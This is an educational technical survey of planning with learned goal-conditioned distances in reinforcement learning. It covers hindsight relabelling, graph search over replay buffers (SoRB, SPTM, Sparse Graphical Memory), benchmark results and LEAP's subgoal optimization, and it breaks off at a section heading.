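# Planning with learned goal-conditioned distances and subgoals

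## Goal-conditioned policies, learned distances and what counts as search

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a single agent to pursue many different goals by giving it the goal as an input. For a robot, the goal might be a set of coordinates in a maze or a photograph of the place it should drive to. Such agents tend to do well when the goal is close and badly when it is far away. Some methods address this by adding a planner. The agent learns during training to estimate how many steps separate one situation from another, and the planner can use these estimates to choose intermediate goals and give them to the agent one at a time.

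A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, such as a robot's position and joint angles, or a camera image. The agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. A policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that picks the action. An ordinary policy takes only the current state s and serves one task, while a goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal g. In most of the work relevant here, the goal is another state.

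Reinforcement learning trains a policy on rewards, which are numbers the agent receives as it acts. A reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the discounted total of the rewards the agent can expect from there on. When the reward depends on the goal, so does the value, and the function to learn becomes V(s, g), the value of state s for goal g. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) proposed a single network for all states and goals, and showed that it could give usable values for goals absent from its training. A policy can then choose, in each state, the action that leads to the best value for the current goal.

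### Learning from goals the agent missed

Rewards in goal-reaching problems are sparse. The agent receives the same signal at every step until it reaches the goal, so an untrained agent that never gets there has nothing to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, the starting and target patterns are random, and the reward is -1 until the two match. Forty bits have about a trillion patterns, so random flipping will practically never reach the target. The deep Q-network, a standard algorithm at the time, solved the task only up to 13 bits.

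Their remedy, hindsight relabelling, treats a state the agent reached as though it had been the goal. They compare it to a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net but would have scored if the net had been a little further over. When an episode with goal g ends in some other state, the algorithm stores every step at least twice, once with g as the goal and once with the final state as the goal, and recomputes the rewards for the second copy. If the episode took three steps, the second copy correctly shows how to reach that final state in three steps.

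Relabelling is legitimate because the goal affected only the agent's choice of actions, not how the environment responded to them. It requires an off-policy learning algorithm, which can learn from actions that a different policy chose. With relabelling, the same deep Q-network solved the bit-flipping task for up to 50 bits. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects using only success-or-failure rewards, then ran the resulting policies on a physical arm.

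Relabelling matters even more in offline training, where the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. The recordings have no goals, so the learner supplies them. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Opryshko, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports the mixture of goals that two common offline methods use: 50% are states from later in the same trajectory, on average about 100 steps ahead, 20% are the current state, and 30% are random states from the dataset.

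With the random goals, there may be no recorded trajectory from s to g. The learner estimates a value for such a pair by setting the value of each state to the immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. Information about g then spreads backwards along the trajectories that reach g, and to other trajectories that pass through the same or similar states. Researchers call joining separate trajectories in this way stitching. Errors can build up because each update uses one estimate to correct another.

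### From values to distances

Suppose the environment is deterministic and the best policy needs d steps to get from s to g. Opryshko and colleagues show how to convert value to distance under the two usual reward conventions.

Under one convention the agent earns 1 on reaching the goal and 0 before that. A reward of 1 that lies d steps ahead has the discounted worth γ^d, so

V = γ^d, and therefore d = log_γ V.

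The other convention charges the agent -1 for every step until it stands at the goal, where the charge stops. The value is then a geometric sum:

V = -(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(d-1)) = -(1 - γ^d)/(1 - γ).

Multiplying by (1 - γ) and rearranging gives γ^d = 1 + (1 - γ)V, and so

d = log_γ(1 + (1 - γ)V).

The expression inside that logarithm equals the value under the reward-at-the-goal convention. The two conventions therefore carry the same information on different scales.

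A third possibility is to give a reward of -1 per step and not discount. The value is then the negative of the distance, V = -d. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) adopted this form from work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993. It is simpler, but a goal that the agent can never reach has a value of minus infinity, which an ordinary network cannot output. Discounting keeps every value above -1/(1 - γ), which is -100 when γ = 0.99, but it also gives all long distances nearly the same value, just above that bound.

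The table below uses γ = 0.99 and a reward of -1 per step. Its last two columns show the distance the formula gives when the network's value is off by 0.3 in either direction.

| True distance in steps | Value V | Change in V from one extra step | Distance if V is 0.3 too high | Distance if V is 0.3 too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | -9.56 | 0.904 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| 100 | -63.40 | 0.366 | 99.2 | 100.8 |
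| 110 | -66.90 | 0.331 | 109.1 | 110.9 |
| 500 | -99.34 | 0.0066 | 463 | 561 |
| 600 | -99.76 | 0.0024 | 519 | undefined |

Going from 100 to 110 steps changes the value by 3.5, while going from 500 to 600 steps, a change in distance ten times as large, changes it by only about 0.4. At 100 steps, an error of 0.3 is less than half a percent of the value and shifts the estimated distance by less than one step. At 500 steps, the same error shifts the estimate by 37 or 61 steps, depending on its sign. At 600 steps, it can push the value below -100, where the logarithm used to recover the distance is undefined. Opryshko and colleagues avoid this by clipping the value to at least 0.001 above -100. With γ = 0.99, this caps the estimated distance at about 1,146 steps, so all goals further away than that get the same estimate.

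The same compression affects the choice of actions. Ten steps from the goal, a step in the right direction leads to a state whose value is 1.8 higher than a step in the wrong direction. At 500 steps the difference is only 0.013, which is smaller than a modest error in the network. The agent can therefore pick the right action near the goal even with a rough value function, but far from the goal its choice is close to random or follows the network's systematic errors.

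Distant goals can become hard to tell apart even without discounting. Eysenbach and colleagues did not use discounting, but to avoid infinite values they put all distances beyond a fixed maximum into one category. In two simple two-dimensional environments, where even the best route often took more than 100 steps, their policy reached nearby goals but failed at distant ones.

Both logarithmic formulas also assume that the same action always has the same result, so chance can distort the distances they give. Suppose the agent reaches its goal in 10 steps half of the time and never reaches it otherwise. With a reward of 1 at the goal, the value is half of 0.99^10, or about 0.45. The formula turns this into a distance of 79 steps, the same as for a goal that the agent always reaches in 79 steps.

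### Distances that add up

The upper rows of the table suggest splitting a long journey into short hops. If a 500-step journey is split into 20 hops of 25 steps, an error of 0.3 in the value changes the estimated length of each hop by about 0.4 steps. The total is then off by at most about 8 steps, even if all the errors point the same way, whereas a single estimate for the whole journey could be off by 61. This assumes errors of equal size at every distance, which if anything favors the single estimate. The policy also benefits, since it only has to cover 25 steps at a time.

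For such sums to mean anything, the distances have to fit together. The condition is the triangle inequality: for any three states a, b and c,

d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c).

True shortest distances always satisfy the triangle inequality, d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c), because going through b is one way to get from a to c, and the shortest route cannot be longer. A metric, the standard mathematical notion of distance, must also be symmetric, with d(a, b) = d(b, a). Step counts are often not symmetric. For example, a robot may drop off a ledge in one step and need fifty to get back up. A distance that satisfies the triangle inequality but need not be symmetric is called a quasimetric. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) bases its method on the fact that optimal goal-reaching values have this structure.

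The distances from a network that has learned its values in the ordinary way may violate the triangle inequality. Opryshko and colleagues measured the violations in two very large simulated mazes by drawing a million random triples of states for each of several methods. For GCIQL and HIQL, two methods without a built-in triangle inequality, the direct distance exceeded the sum of the two legs in 0.2% to 5.6% of the triples, by an average of 575 to 588 steps. When they drew triples in which every distance fell below a short threshold, violations were more common, at 8% to 13%, but averaged only 1.2 to 3.1 steps. The learned distances were nearly consistent over short ranges but could be very inconsistent over long ones, as one would expect from the arithmetic of discounting.

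A violation can help or hurt a planner, depending on which estimate is wrong. If the direct estimate is too long, adding up the legs gives a better one. If one of the legs is much too short, it creates a false shortcut, known as a wormhole, and the planner will route the agent through it.

### Dijkstra's algorithm

A planner that adds up short hops needs a way to find the best chain of them. The standard method is the shortest-path algorithm that Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1956. It works on a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by connections (edges) that each have a length. Here the nodes are states the agent has seen, and the length of an edge is the learned distance from one state to the other. Edges have a direction because the way back may be longer.

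Suppose there is a start S, a goal G and three remembered states A, B and C, with these learned distances: S to A 20, S to B 50, A to B 20, A to C 70, B to C 25, B to G 90, and C to G 30. The algorithm keeps a provisional distance from S to every node. It repeatedly settles the unsettled node with the smallest provisional distance and checks whether going through that node shortens the path to any of its neighbours.

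| Node settled | A | B | C | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, at 0 | 20 | 50 | none yet | none yet |
| A, at 20 | 20 | 40 | 90 | none yet |
| B, at 40 | 20 | 40 | 65 | 130 |
| C, at 65 | 20 | 40 | 65 | 95 |
| G, at 95 | 20 | 40 | 65 | 95 |

Settling A lowers the distance to B from 50 to 40, because 20 + 20 is less than the direct 50. Settling B lowers the distance to C from 90 to 65, and settling C lowers the distance to G from 130 to 95. A settled distance is final because no edge has negative length, so a route through a more distant node cannot be shorter. Tracing the improvements back from G gives the path S, A, B, C, G, which takes 95 steps.

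Three direct edges in this graph, S to B, A to C and B to G, break the triangle inequality by being too long, so the search avoids them. It has no similar way to avoid an edge that is too short. The planner now gives A to the goal-conditioned policy as a temporary goal, or subgoal, then B, then C, and finally G. No hop is longer than 30 steps, so each is in the range where the policy is most likely to succeed.

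### The benchmark

Much of the evidence on these methods since 2024 comes from *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a collection of simulated tasks for offline goal-conditioned learning. It includes 85 datasets in eight types of environment, along with tuned implementations of six existing methods. In some tasks, a robot arm stacks cubes or presses the buttons of a puzzle, and one task involves drawing. Planners have mainly been tested on its mazes.

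Three bodies move through the mazes. The point is a dot on a plane and needs no skill to move. The ant is a four-legged robot with 8 controllable joints, and the humanoid has 21, so both must learn to walk as well as navigate. The ordinary layouts come in medium, large and giant sizes, and the humanoid needs up to 3,000 steps to cross the giant one. Some versions of the ant and humanoid tasks use small camera images instead of a numerical description of the state.

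The recordings come in three kinds. In the navigate datasets, a competent but noisy policy travels to one random goal after another. The stitch datasets contain only trips of at most four maze cells, so the learner may have to join up to eight of them to solve a task. The explore datasets record an agent that changes direction at random every ten steps, with a good deal of added noise. They cover the maze well but contain almost no purposeful travel.

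A fourth layout, teleport, is the same size as the large maze but adds randomness. An agent that enters a black hole immediately comes out of a random one of three white holes, one of which is a dead end. A learner that learns only from the lucky outcomes will overestimate how useful the teleporters are.

Scores throughout are success rates, meaning the percentage of attempts in which the agent reaches the goal before time runs out, averaged over five fixed start-goal pairs per task. The scores below all come from Park and colleagues and compare two of their six methods. GCIQL learns a single goal-conditioned policy, and HIQL adds a second learned policy that proposes subgoals.

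| Body and dataset | Method | Medium | Large | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, navigate | GCIQL | 53 | 34 | 0 |
| Ant, navigate | GCIQL | 71 | 34 | 0 |
| Ant, navigate | HIQL | 96 | 91 | 65 |
| Ant, stitch | GCIQL | 29 | 7 | 0 |
| Ant, stitch | HIQL | 94 | 67 | 2 |
| Humanoid, navigate | HIQL | 89 | 49 | 12 |

In the first row, moving the point takes no skill, so difficulties with walking cannot explain why GCIQL's success drops to zero in the giant maze. Both HIQL rows for the ant are for the giant maze and differ only in the recordings. Success falls from 65% to 2% when every recorded trip is short.

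Opryshko and colleagues tested the effect of distance more directly than a comparison between mazes can, since larger and smaller mazes also differ in other ways. In the giant ant maze, they placed goals n steps ahead along an expert's route and allowed the policy 1.5n steps to get there. The policies they compared succeeded less often as n grew. They also found that the GCIQL policy for the humanoid was unreliable even over short distances.

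Park and colleagues aimed to include at least one task of each type on which the best existing method succeeded 20% to 30% of the time. A jump from near zero to 80% in a giant maze is a real gain on a task chosen for being hard, but it is little evidence of how often such tasks come up elsewhere.

### What counts as search

Dijkstra's algorithm is clearly search. Whether a trained policy also searches is harder to settle, partly because the word suggests a mechanism that lists many candidate plans and discards the bad ones. In 2022, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a definition of general-purpose search that leaves the mechanism open. He defined it as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly wide class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. One can judge whether the process works by checking the plan against the goal.

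The definition excludes gathering information and carrying out the plan, and it doesn't require the process to solve every conceivable problem. Wentworth gives route-finding as one example. A procedure that looks for a road from Los Angeles to Seattle can look for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento in the same way, so it can work on parts of its own problem.

He stresses that such a process is retargetable, meaning that someone can point it at a different goal by changing its input, without rebuilding or retraining it. In the five-node graph, for example, if the destination is C instead of G and the distances and algorithm stay the same, the answer becomes S, A, B, C at 65 steps.

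Efficient search also needs heuristics, which are estimates that direct it to promising places first. Wentworth argues that good heuristics depend heavily on the environment and rather little on the goal. For example, straight-line distance helps with nearly any road trip but not with moderating an online debate. A learned distance is similar in that one function V(s, g), trained on recordings from one maze, gives estimates for every destination in that maze.

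A goal-conditioned policy already meets part of the definition without a planner, because the same network with the same weights produces actions toward a different goal when g changes. But it returns one action at a time, and nothing in its design compares routes. One could reply that the sequence of actions it produces on the way to a goal amounts to a plan, and that a network might compare routes internally even if its designers didn't program it to.

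A planner might add only range, so that an agent that can already pursue different goals can reach them from 500 steps away as well as from 25. Or it might supply the search itself, by explicitly comparing routes and producing a list of subgoals that a person could read before the agent moves.

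## Graph search over remembered states (Search on the Replay Buffer, 2019)

A simple way to add a planner is to run Dijkstra's algorithm over states the agent has already seen. Search on the Replay Buffer (SoRB; Eysenbach et al., 2019) does this with the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which an off-policy algorithm learns, by using the stored states as the nodes of a graph. SoRB and its 2020 successor, Sparse Graphical Memory, are now mostly of historical interest, since later work dropped SoRB's special distance estimator. They are still the clearest examples of a problem that affects every planner of this kind, which is that a search for short paths tends to find the places where the distance estimates are wrong.

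A conventional path planner needs valid states, the distances between them, and a controller that can move between nearby states. Engineers can provide all of this for a robot with a floor plan. This is much harder when the agent sees only images, because the planner would have to generate realistic images of places and estimate how far apart they are. SoRB takes its states from the replay buffer, so every node is a real observation. A single goal-conditioned agent provides both the distances and the controller.

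### From stored observations to a subgoal

In their image experiments, Eysenbach and colleagues trained the agent from a buffer of 100,000 observations and searched over a graph with 1,000 observations as nodes. The value network supplies the length of a directed edge for every ordered pair of nodes. The algorithm then discards every edge longer than a cutoff called MAXDIST, which was only 3 steps in these experiments.

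The method needs the cutoff because, as Eysenbach and colleagues point out, going straight to the goal is in theory always a shortest path. If the learned distances were exact and the graph kept its long edges, the planner could simply give the policy the final goal, which the policy cannot reach. Without the long edges, the planner has to build its route from hops the policy can manage. SoRB is sensitive to the cutoff. If it is too small, the graph breaks into pieces and the search finds no path, while a cutoff that is too large adds more pairs of states that are further apart than the network estimates.

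To reach a goal, the algorithm temporarily adds the current state and the goal to the graph, applying the same cutoff, and finds the shortest path between them. It gives the policy only the first subgoal on that path. After the policy takes one action, the algorithm plans again from the agent's new state, so it finds a new route if the agent drifts off the old one.

The agent skips the remaining subgoals and heads straight for the goal if the goal is within MAXDIST and no further away than the first subgoal. If the search finds no path, the policy also receives the final goal, as it would without a planner.

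Planning from scratch at every step would be slow because, with 1,000 stored states, it needs about a million distance estimates, each requiring a run of the neural network. The search itself is fast. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore compute a table D of shortest-path lengths between all pairs of stored states ahead of time and refresh it periodically. They fill it with the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which takes each stored state in turn and checks, for every pair, whether a route through that state is shorter than the best found so far. For n states, this takes n² network evaluations and on the order of n³ simple arithmetic operations, which is about a billion operations when n is 1,000.

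With the table in place, the length of the best route from the current state s to the goal g is

min( d(s, g), min over u and v of [ d(s, u) + D(u, v) + d(v, g) ] ),

where u is the stored state at which the route enters the graph and v the one at which it leaves. The network now has to estimate only the distances from s to each stored state, from each stored state to g, and from s directly to g. That makes about 2,000 evaluations per decision instead of a million.

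### Distances in bins

Because SoRB doesn't discount its rewards, an unreachable goal would have a value of minus infinity. Eysenbach and colleagues tried clipping the values to a fixed range, but found the clipped networks hard to train. They used distributional reinforcement learning instead, in which the network outputs a probability for each possible value rather than a single number.

In SoRB, the possible values are distances sorted into bins, one for each number of steps, and the last bin is the shared category for very distant and unreachable goals. Suppose there are five bins, for distances of 0, 1, 2, 3, and 4 or more. After an action, the agent is in a new state, and the network gives these probabilities for the distance still to go:

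| Distance in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the new state | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Training target for the previous state | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The previous state was one step further from the goal, so its target is the same probabilities moved one bin to the right. Any probability that would move past the last bin stays there. If the state is already the goal, the target puts all the probability on zero. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its predictions and these targets, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

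The same rule handles unreachable goals. Once all the probability is in the last bin, another shift leaves it there, so the estimate stays constant instead of falling toward minus infinity.

C51, the distributional method that SoRB builds on, usually needs a more complicated update. It spreads possible returns over an evenly spaced grid with fixed limits, as *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes. Each update shifts the grid points by the reward and shrinks them by the discount factor. The shifted points generally don't line up with the original grid, so the algorithm has to redistribute their probabilities among the original points, a step set out in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019). SoRB uses a reward of exactly -1 and no discounting, so every point lands on its neighbour and the algorithm only has to merge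 the probabilities at the end of the grid.

### Why a search finds the errors

The network has to estimate distances between states that never occurred together in training. Some of these estimates will create wormholes, which are false shortcuts between distant states, and even a low error rate can severely harm planning.

With 1,000 stored states there are 999,000 ordered pairs. Suppose the network is right about 99.9% of them but gives the other 0.1% a distance below the cutoff when the states are really far apart. The graph then contains about 1,000 false edges, or wormholes. If the goal is 20 steps away and each hop covers at most 3 steps, the shortest route without wormholes has a length of 20 and needs at least seven hops. But suppose some state u is 2 steps from the start, some state v is 2 steps from the goal, and the network estimates that u and v are 2 steps apart when they are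 really 17 apart. The route through u and v then has an estimated length of 6, so a search for the shortest route will choose it over every route without wormholes.

Such a shortcut is likely to exist. If 50 stored states are within a short hop of the start and another 50 are within a short hop of the goal, there are 2,500 ways to pair a state from the first group with one from the second. If 0.1% of pairs are wrongly estimated to be close, the expected number of false shortcuts is 2.5. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 - 0.999^2500, or about 92%. Even this low error rate can therefore spoil most journeys, and the calculation leaves out routes that combine a false shortcut with several accurately estimated hops.

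Real errors are not independent and tend to cluster in places that look alike, so some journeys will be safe and others will fail every time. Still, the example shows how planning changes the effect of an error. A policy without a planner uses the estimates for one goal at a time, so a mistake about some other pair of states does no harm, but a planner compares routes through all the pairs and selects the distances that are most underestimated. Overestimating a distance only removes one edge, and there are usually others nearby.

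Replanning doesn't necessarily help, because SoRB keeps no record of failed hops. If the agent reaches u and then runs into a wall while trying to reach v, the next search uses the same table with the same false edge.

Eysenbach and colleagues dealt with wormholes by training an ensemble of three value networks, with separate weights, on the same data. The planner takes either the largest or the average of their estimates. If each network had an independent 0.1% chance of error on a given pair, all three would be wrong about once in a billion pairs, and taking the largest estimate would remove practically every wormhole from a graph of this size. Averaging worked about as well, which makes sense with a cutoff of only 3 steps. If two networks estimate 18 steps and the third estimates 2, the average is 12.7, far above the cutoff.

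This protection depends on the networks making different mistakes. Eysenbach and colleagues tried sharing the image-processing layers among the three networks to save time, but the distance estimates became highly correlated and the wormholes came back.

### Tests in simulated houses

In the two simple mazes described earlier, the policy alone failed at distant goals. Adding search to the same policy let the agent reach goals more than 100 steps away with little drop in its success rate. The agent sometimes first moved away from the goal to get through a hallway. Eysenbach and colleagues had adjusted these mazes to help the policy alone, adding random noise to its movements so that it would not get stuck in corners.

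The harder test used SUNCG, a collection of simulated 3D houses. The agent saw a low-resolution panorama made of four images, in either color or depth, and its goal was another panorama. It could move north, south, east or west. Eysenbach and colleagues drew 30 pairs of start and goal at each of several distances from 2 to 20 steps, and gave the agent 100 steps to come within a meter of the goal. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

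SoRB succeeded about 90% of the time, even when the goal was 20 steps away, while success fell quickly with distance for all four earlier methods in the comparison. One of these was C51, the learning method SoRB uses, run without the search, so comparing the two comes close to isolating what the planner added. The earlier methods also received more tuning, with over 1,000 experiments between them, more than ten times as many as SoRB. Most of the work took place in one house, which the researchers chose for its single floor and several rooms, but a second house gave nearly identical results.

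They then removed parts of the distance estimator. Without the bins, SoRB did worse than an agent moving at random. Using an ensemble instead of a single network had a smaller effect, improving success by 10% to 20% for goals at least 10 steps away. Distant goals should benefit most, since a longer route gives the search more opportunities to use a wormhole. Surprisingly, shrinking the search buffer from 1,000 observations to 100 didn't noticeably reduce success. A graph of 100 observations has 9,900 ordered pairs, so at the error rate assumed above it would contain about 10 wormholes instead of 1,000.

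The result for the bins may have more to do with SoRB's undiscounted reward than with planning in general. Opryshko and colleagues later planned successfully with ordinary value functions, without bins or an ensemble. They used soft penalties on long edges instead of a strict cutoff.

Eysenbach and colleagues also tried to use the planner to improve the value network. When the search found a shorter route than the network had estimated, they trained the network on the shorter length. This slowed learning and sometimes prevented it from converging. They suspected that learning depends on comparing the values of different actions in the same state, and that correcting the overall distance did not improve those comparisons or even made them worse.

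In the last experiment, Eysenbach and colleagues trained the agent in 100 houses and tested it in 22 others without changing the network's weights. In each new house, they collected 1,000 random observations to build the graph.

| Distance to goal in a new house | Policy alone | Policy with search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | under 20% | almost 80% |
| 20 steps | near 0% | 40% |

The network had learned something about distance that carried over to houses it had never seen, and the planner needed only a new set of nodes. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search, because the planner had 1,000 observations of the new house that the policy alone had no way to use. Success at 20 steps was also less than half of what SoRB had achieved in a house it had trained in.

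### Comparison with Semi-Parametric Topological Memory

An earlier method, Semi-Parametric Topological Memory (SPTM), also searched a graph of remembered images. *Semi-parametric Topological Memory for Navigation* (Savinov, Dosovitskiy and Koltun, 2018) introduced it for navigating unfamiliar mazes in the video game Doom. In the house experiment, SPTM came second to SoRB and ahead of the three other earlier methods.

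SPTM trains a network to classify two images as close or far apart, rather than to estimate the number of steps between them. The training data are recordings of an agent moving at random. Images at most 20 steps apart in a recording count as close, and images at least 100 steps apart count as far. In a new maze, SPTM receives a recording of someone walking around for about five minutes and turns each image it keeps into a graph node. It connects consecutive images and adds a shortcut wherever the network assigns a high probability that two images from different times show nearly the same place. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the path with the fewest edges, and the agent heads for the furthest node on it that the network still rates as reachable. A second network, trained on the same kind of random movement, chooses the actions.

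Savinov and colleagues tested their method in seven new mazes, with 96 attempts in each, and it reached the goal every time. The best of their comparison agents, which had no graph, averaged 34%. In one maze, the shortcuts reduced the average path to the goal from 990 edges to 155, and removing them lowered success there from 100% to 50%. They set a strict threshold for adding shortcuts to avoid false ones. Their recordings were also good because a person had walked through each maze.

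In the house experiment, SPTM came second, far behind SoRB. The two systems differ in both the policy and the distance estimate, so Eysenbach and colleagues tested these separately. Without search, SPTM's policy was better than SoRB's. When they put SPTM's policy into SoRB and kept SoRB's graph, success didn't change. Every subgoal was within 3 steps, and both policies could handle such short trips.

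Search on the Replay Buffer tested how well each distance estimate separated pairs of states that the policy could travel between from pairs that it couldn't. The measure was the area under a precision-recall curve, which depends only on how a method ranks the pairs, so it can compare step counts with probabilities. SoRB scored 22% higher than SPTM on average. The paper's explanation is that SPTM learns distances from random movement, although the agent that uses them moves with a purpose. A random walker keeps doubling back, so it may take 100 steps to reach a place that a purposeful agent could reach in five. The experiment traces SoRB's advantage to the map, as one would expect if wormholes and missing edges are the main cause of failure.

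### Merging states and testing edges

The conference reviewers had asked Eysenbach and colleagues to discuss how the buffer could be designed and optimized. Emmons, Jain and colleagues took up this question in *Sparse Graphical Memory for Robust Planning* (2020). They looked for a way to keep fewer nodes without losing any part of the map, because the number of possible false edges grows with the square of the number of nodes.

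Deleting observations at random may cut the graph in two, because the only observation of a doorway is as likely to be deleted as any one of a hundred views of the same room. Merging images that look alike can combine states from which the agent can reach different goals. Emmons and colleagues give the example of a bottle standing on a table and the same bottle about to fall off the edge. The two images are similar, but the agent can move the bottle back to the middle of the table only from the first state.

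Their criterion, two-way consistency, compares distances instead. Two states s₁ and s₂ are interchangeable if they are about equally far from everywhere in both directions:

C_out = max over w of |d(s₁, w) - d(s₂, w)| ≤ τ

C_in = max over s₀ of |d(s₀, s₁) - d(s₀, s₂)| ≤ τ

The first condition covers trips from s₁ or s₂ to some state w, and the second covers trips to s₁ or s₂ from some state s₀. The threshold τ is the largest difference tolerated. With perfect distances, one condition would be enough. If C_out is at most τ, setting w to s₁ and then to s₂ shows that the two states are within τ steps of each other in both directions. The second condition then follows from the triangle inequality. Learned distances can violate that inequality, so checking both conditions provides some protection.

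The algorithm goes through the buffer once and keeps an observation only if no node already in the graph can replace it. Comparing every pair of states would be slow, so the algorithm first uses a quick visual similarity check to rule out pairs that look very different.

Emmons and colleagues prove a limit on how much this merging can lengthen a route. Suppose the full graph has an edge from a to b, and a' replaces a and b' replaces b. Then d(a', b) is within τ of d(a, b) by the first condition, and d(a', b') is within τ of d(a', b) by the second. Each edge therefore grows by at most 2τ, and a path of k edges by at most 2kτ. If every learned distance is also within ε of the true distance, the new path's length is within kε + 2kτ of the old path's true length.

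The guarantee is loose in practice. In the paper's point maze, τ was 5 and the longest permitted edge was 10, so the bound allows a path made of the longest edges to double in length. The guarantee also doesn't protect against wormholes. The 2kτ term limits the extra length relative to the full graph's shortest path, which may already go through a wormhole. The kε term requires ε to be at least as large as the worst error anywhere, so a single wormhole that underestimates a distance by 100 steps makes ε at least 100.

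Two further steps deal with false edges directly. The first keeps only the edges from each node to its k nearest successors, with k set to 5 or 6, so the number of possible false edges grows linearly with the number of nodes instead of quadratically. This removed many bad edges in the experiments, although a false edge with a very short estimated length can survive. In the second step, called cleanup, the agent picks random goals, plans routes and tries to follow them. Whenever it fails to get from one subgoal to the next, it deletes that edge, which SoRB does not do, and plans again.

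Emmons and colleagues added the method to existing planners in three environments. The middle columns give success rates.

| Environment | Existing planner | Without merging | With merging | Cleanup steps with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze with thin walls, coordinates | SoRB | 28.0% | 100.0% | 400,000 |
| Doom maze, images | SPTM | 39.3% | 60.7% | 114,000 |
| SafetyGym, images | SPTM variant | 68.2% | 92.9% | 1,000,000 |

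Standard goal-conditioned agents without a planner almost never succeeded in any of them. Planning also became faster, taking 0.08 seconds per action in the point maze, compared with 0.55 for SoRB.

The largest gain over SoRB is in a maze designed to expose SoRB's weakness. Emmons and colleagues thinned the maze's walls so that points with nearly the same coordinates could be on opposite sides, which can lead the network to add edges through the walls. SoRB had the same 400,000 steps of cleanup, but its graph had too many false edges to correct in that time. They could not repeat SoRB's image experiments because the SUNCG houses were no longer public.

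In the Doom experiment, Emmons and colleagues randomly cut SPTM's 20,100 images to 2,087, the number their method kept, to make SPTM practical. When they gave SPTM all the images, the graph had 1.7 million edges and took hours to build, but success rose from 39.3% to 55.0% with no cleanup. That is not far from their method's 60.7%, given the uncertainty of several points in both figures. For the most distant goals, the full graph did better, at 35% against 26%. In this maze, the main benefit of merging was a graph a tenth of the size with a similar success rate.

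Most of the remaining failures in Doom came from perceptual aliasing, where two distant places look the same. One route went directly from one wall to an identical wall elsewhere in the maze. An ensemble helps little here because its networks all receive the same two images, which don't distinguish the places. Emmons and colleagues instead compared short sequences of images from around each moment and used the largest of up to 25 distances. This reduced the number of wormholes but didn't eliminate them.

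In SafetyGym, they compared two-way consistency with other ways of choosing which states to keep, before and after a million steps of cleanup.

| How the nodes were chosen | Before cleanup | After cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 31.2% | 64.6% |
| Visual similarity | 31.8% | 77.0% |
| Incoming distances only | 33.6% | 84.1% |
| Outgoing distances only | 28.7% | 86.8% |
| Both directions | 38.2% | 92.9% |

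Before cleanup, the best method of choosing nodes beat random selection by only 7 points. Cleanup, in which the agent tried out the edges, then added 55 points for two-way consistency and 33 for random selection. Merging helped mostly by leaving a graph that the agent could correct in a reasonable time. The agent made these corrections during a million steps of practice in the environment where it was later tested, which is impossible for an agent limited to a fixed set of recordings.

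## Optimizing a sequence of subgoals (LEAP and recursive planners, 2019–2022)

A graph planner can only send the agent to states it has stored. Some planners instead create their own subgoals by treating the whole sequence as a list of numbers to optimize. *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such planner, Latent Embeddings for Abstracted Planning (LEAP). Other researchers soon proposed recursive planners, which pick a subgoal midway and then solve each half as a new problem. These methods are no longer widely used, and more recent ones mostly train a network to propose subgoals. The main difficulty of the older methods, that an optimizer free to invent subgoals can produce impossible ones, still remains.

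### How LEAP scores a plan

LEAP uses a value function with a time limit, taken from an earlier method called temporal difference models (TDMs). V(s, g, t) estimates the negative of the distance that will remain to g after the policy tries for t steps to get there from s. A value of 0 means that the policy arrives in time, and -3 means that it ends up 3 units short. This is a distance in space, unlike the step counts in the previous sections, because LEAP fixes the number of steps in advance. With 100 steps and three subgoals, for example, each of the four legs gets 25 steps.

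In LEAP's main experiments, the states are color images of 48 by 48 pixels. Each image consists of 6,912 numbers, so a plan with three subgoals would have 20,736 numbers to optimize, and nearly every combination of them looks like static. Nasiriany and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses each image into a vector of 16 numbers and a decoder network turns the vector back into an image. A plan with three subgoals then has only 48 numbers to optimize. The training also pushes the vectors toward a standard Gaussian distribution, which is centered on zero, so vectors near zero should decode to realistic images, while distant ones may not.

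The planner looks for the vectors z₁ to z_K that minimize

L = max( |V₁|, |V₂|, …, |V_{K+1}| ) - λ [ log p(z₁) + … + log p(z_K) ].

V₁ is the value of the leg from the current state to the first decoded subgoal, V₂ is the value of the leg from the first subgoal to the second, and V_{K+1} is the value of the leg from the final subgoal to the goal. p is the standard Gaussian density, so the second term penalizes vectors far from zero, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

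Using the maximum scores a plan by its worst leg. Suppose one plan falls 2 units short on each of four legs, while another completes the first three exactly and falls 6 units short on the last. The shortfalls sum to 8 for the first plan and 6 for the second, so minimizing the sum would select the second plan, even though the policy cannot complete its last leg. The maximum shortfalls are 2 and 6, so minimizing the maximum selects the first plan. The maximum also worked better than the sum in the experiments.

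The policy receives only the first subgoal. After 25 steps, LEAP plans again from the agent's current state with two subgoals left to choose, and after another 25 steps it plans again with one left.

### The cross-entropy method

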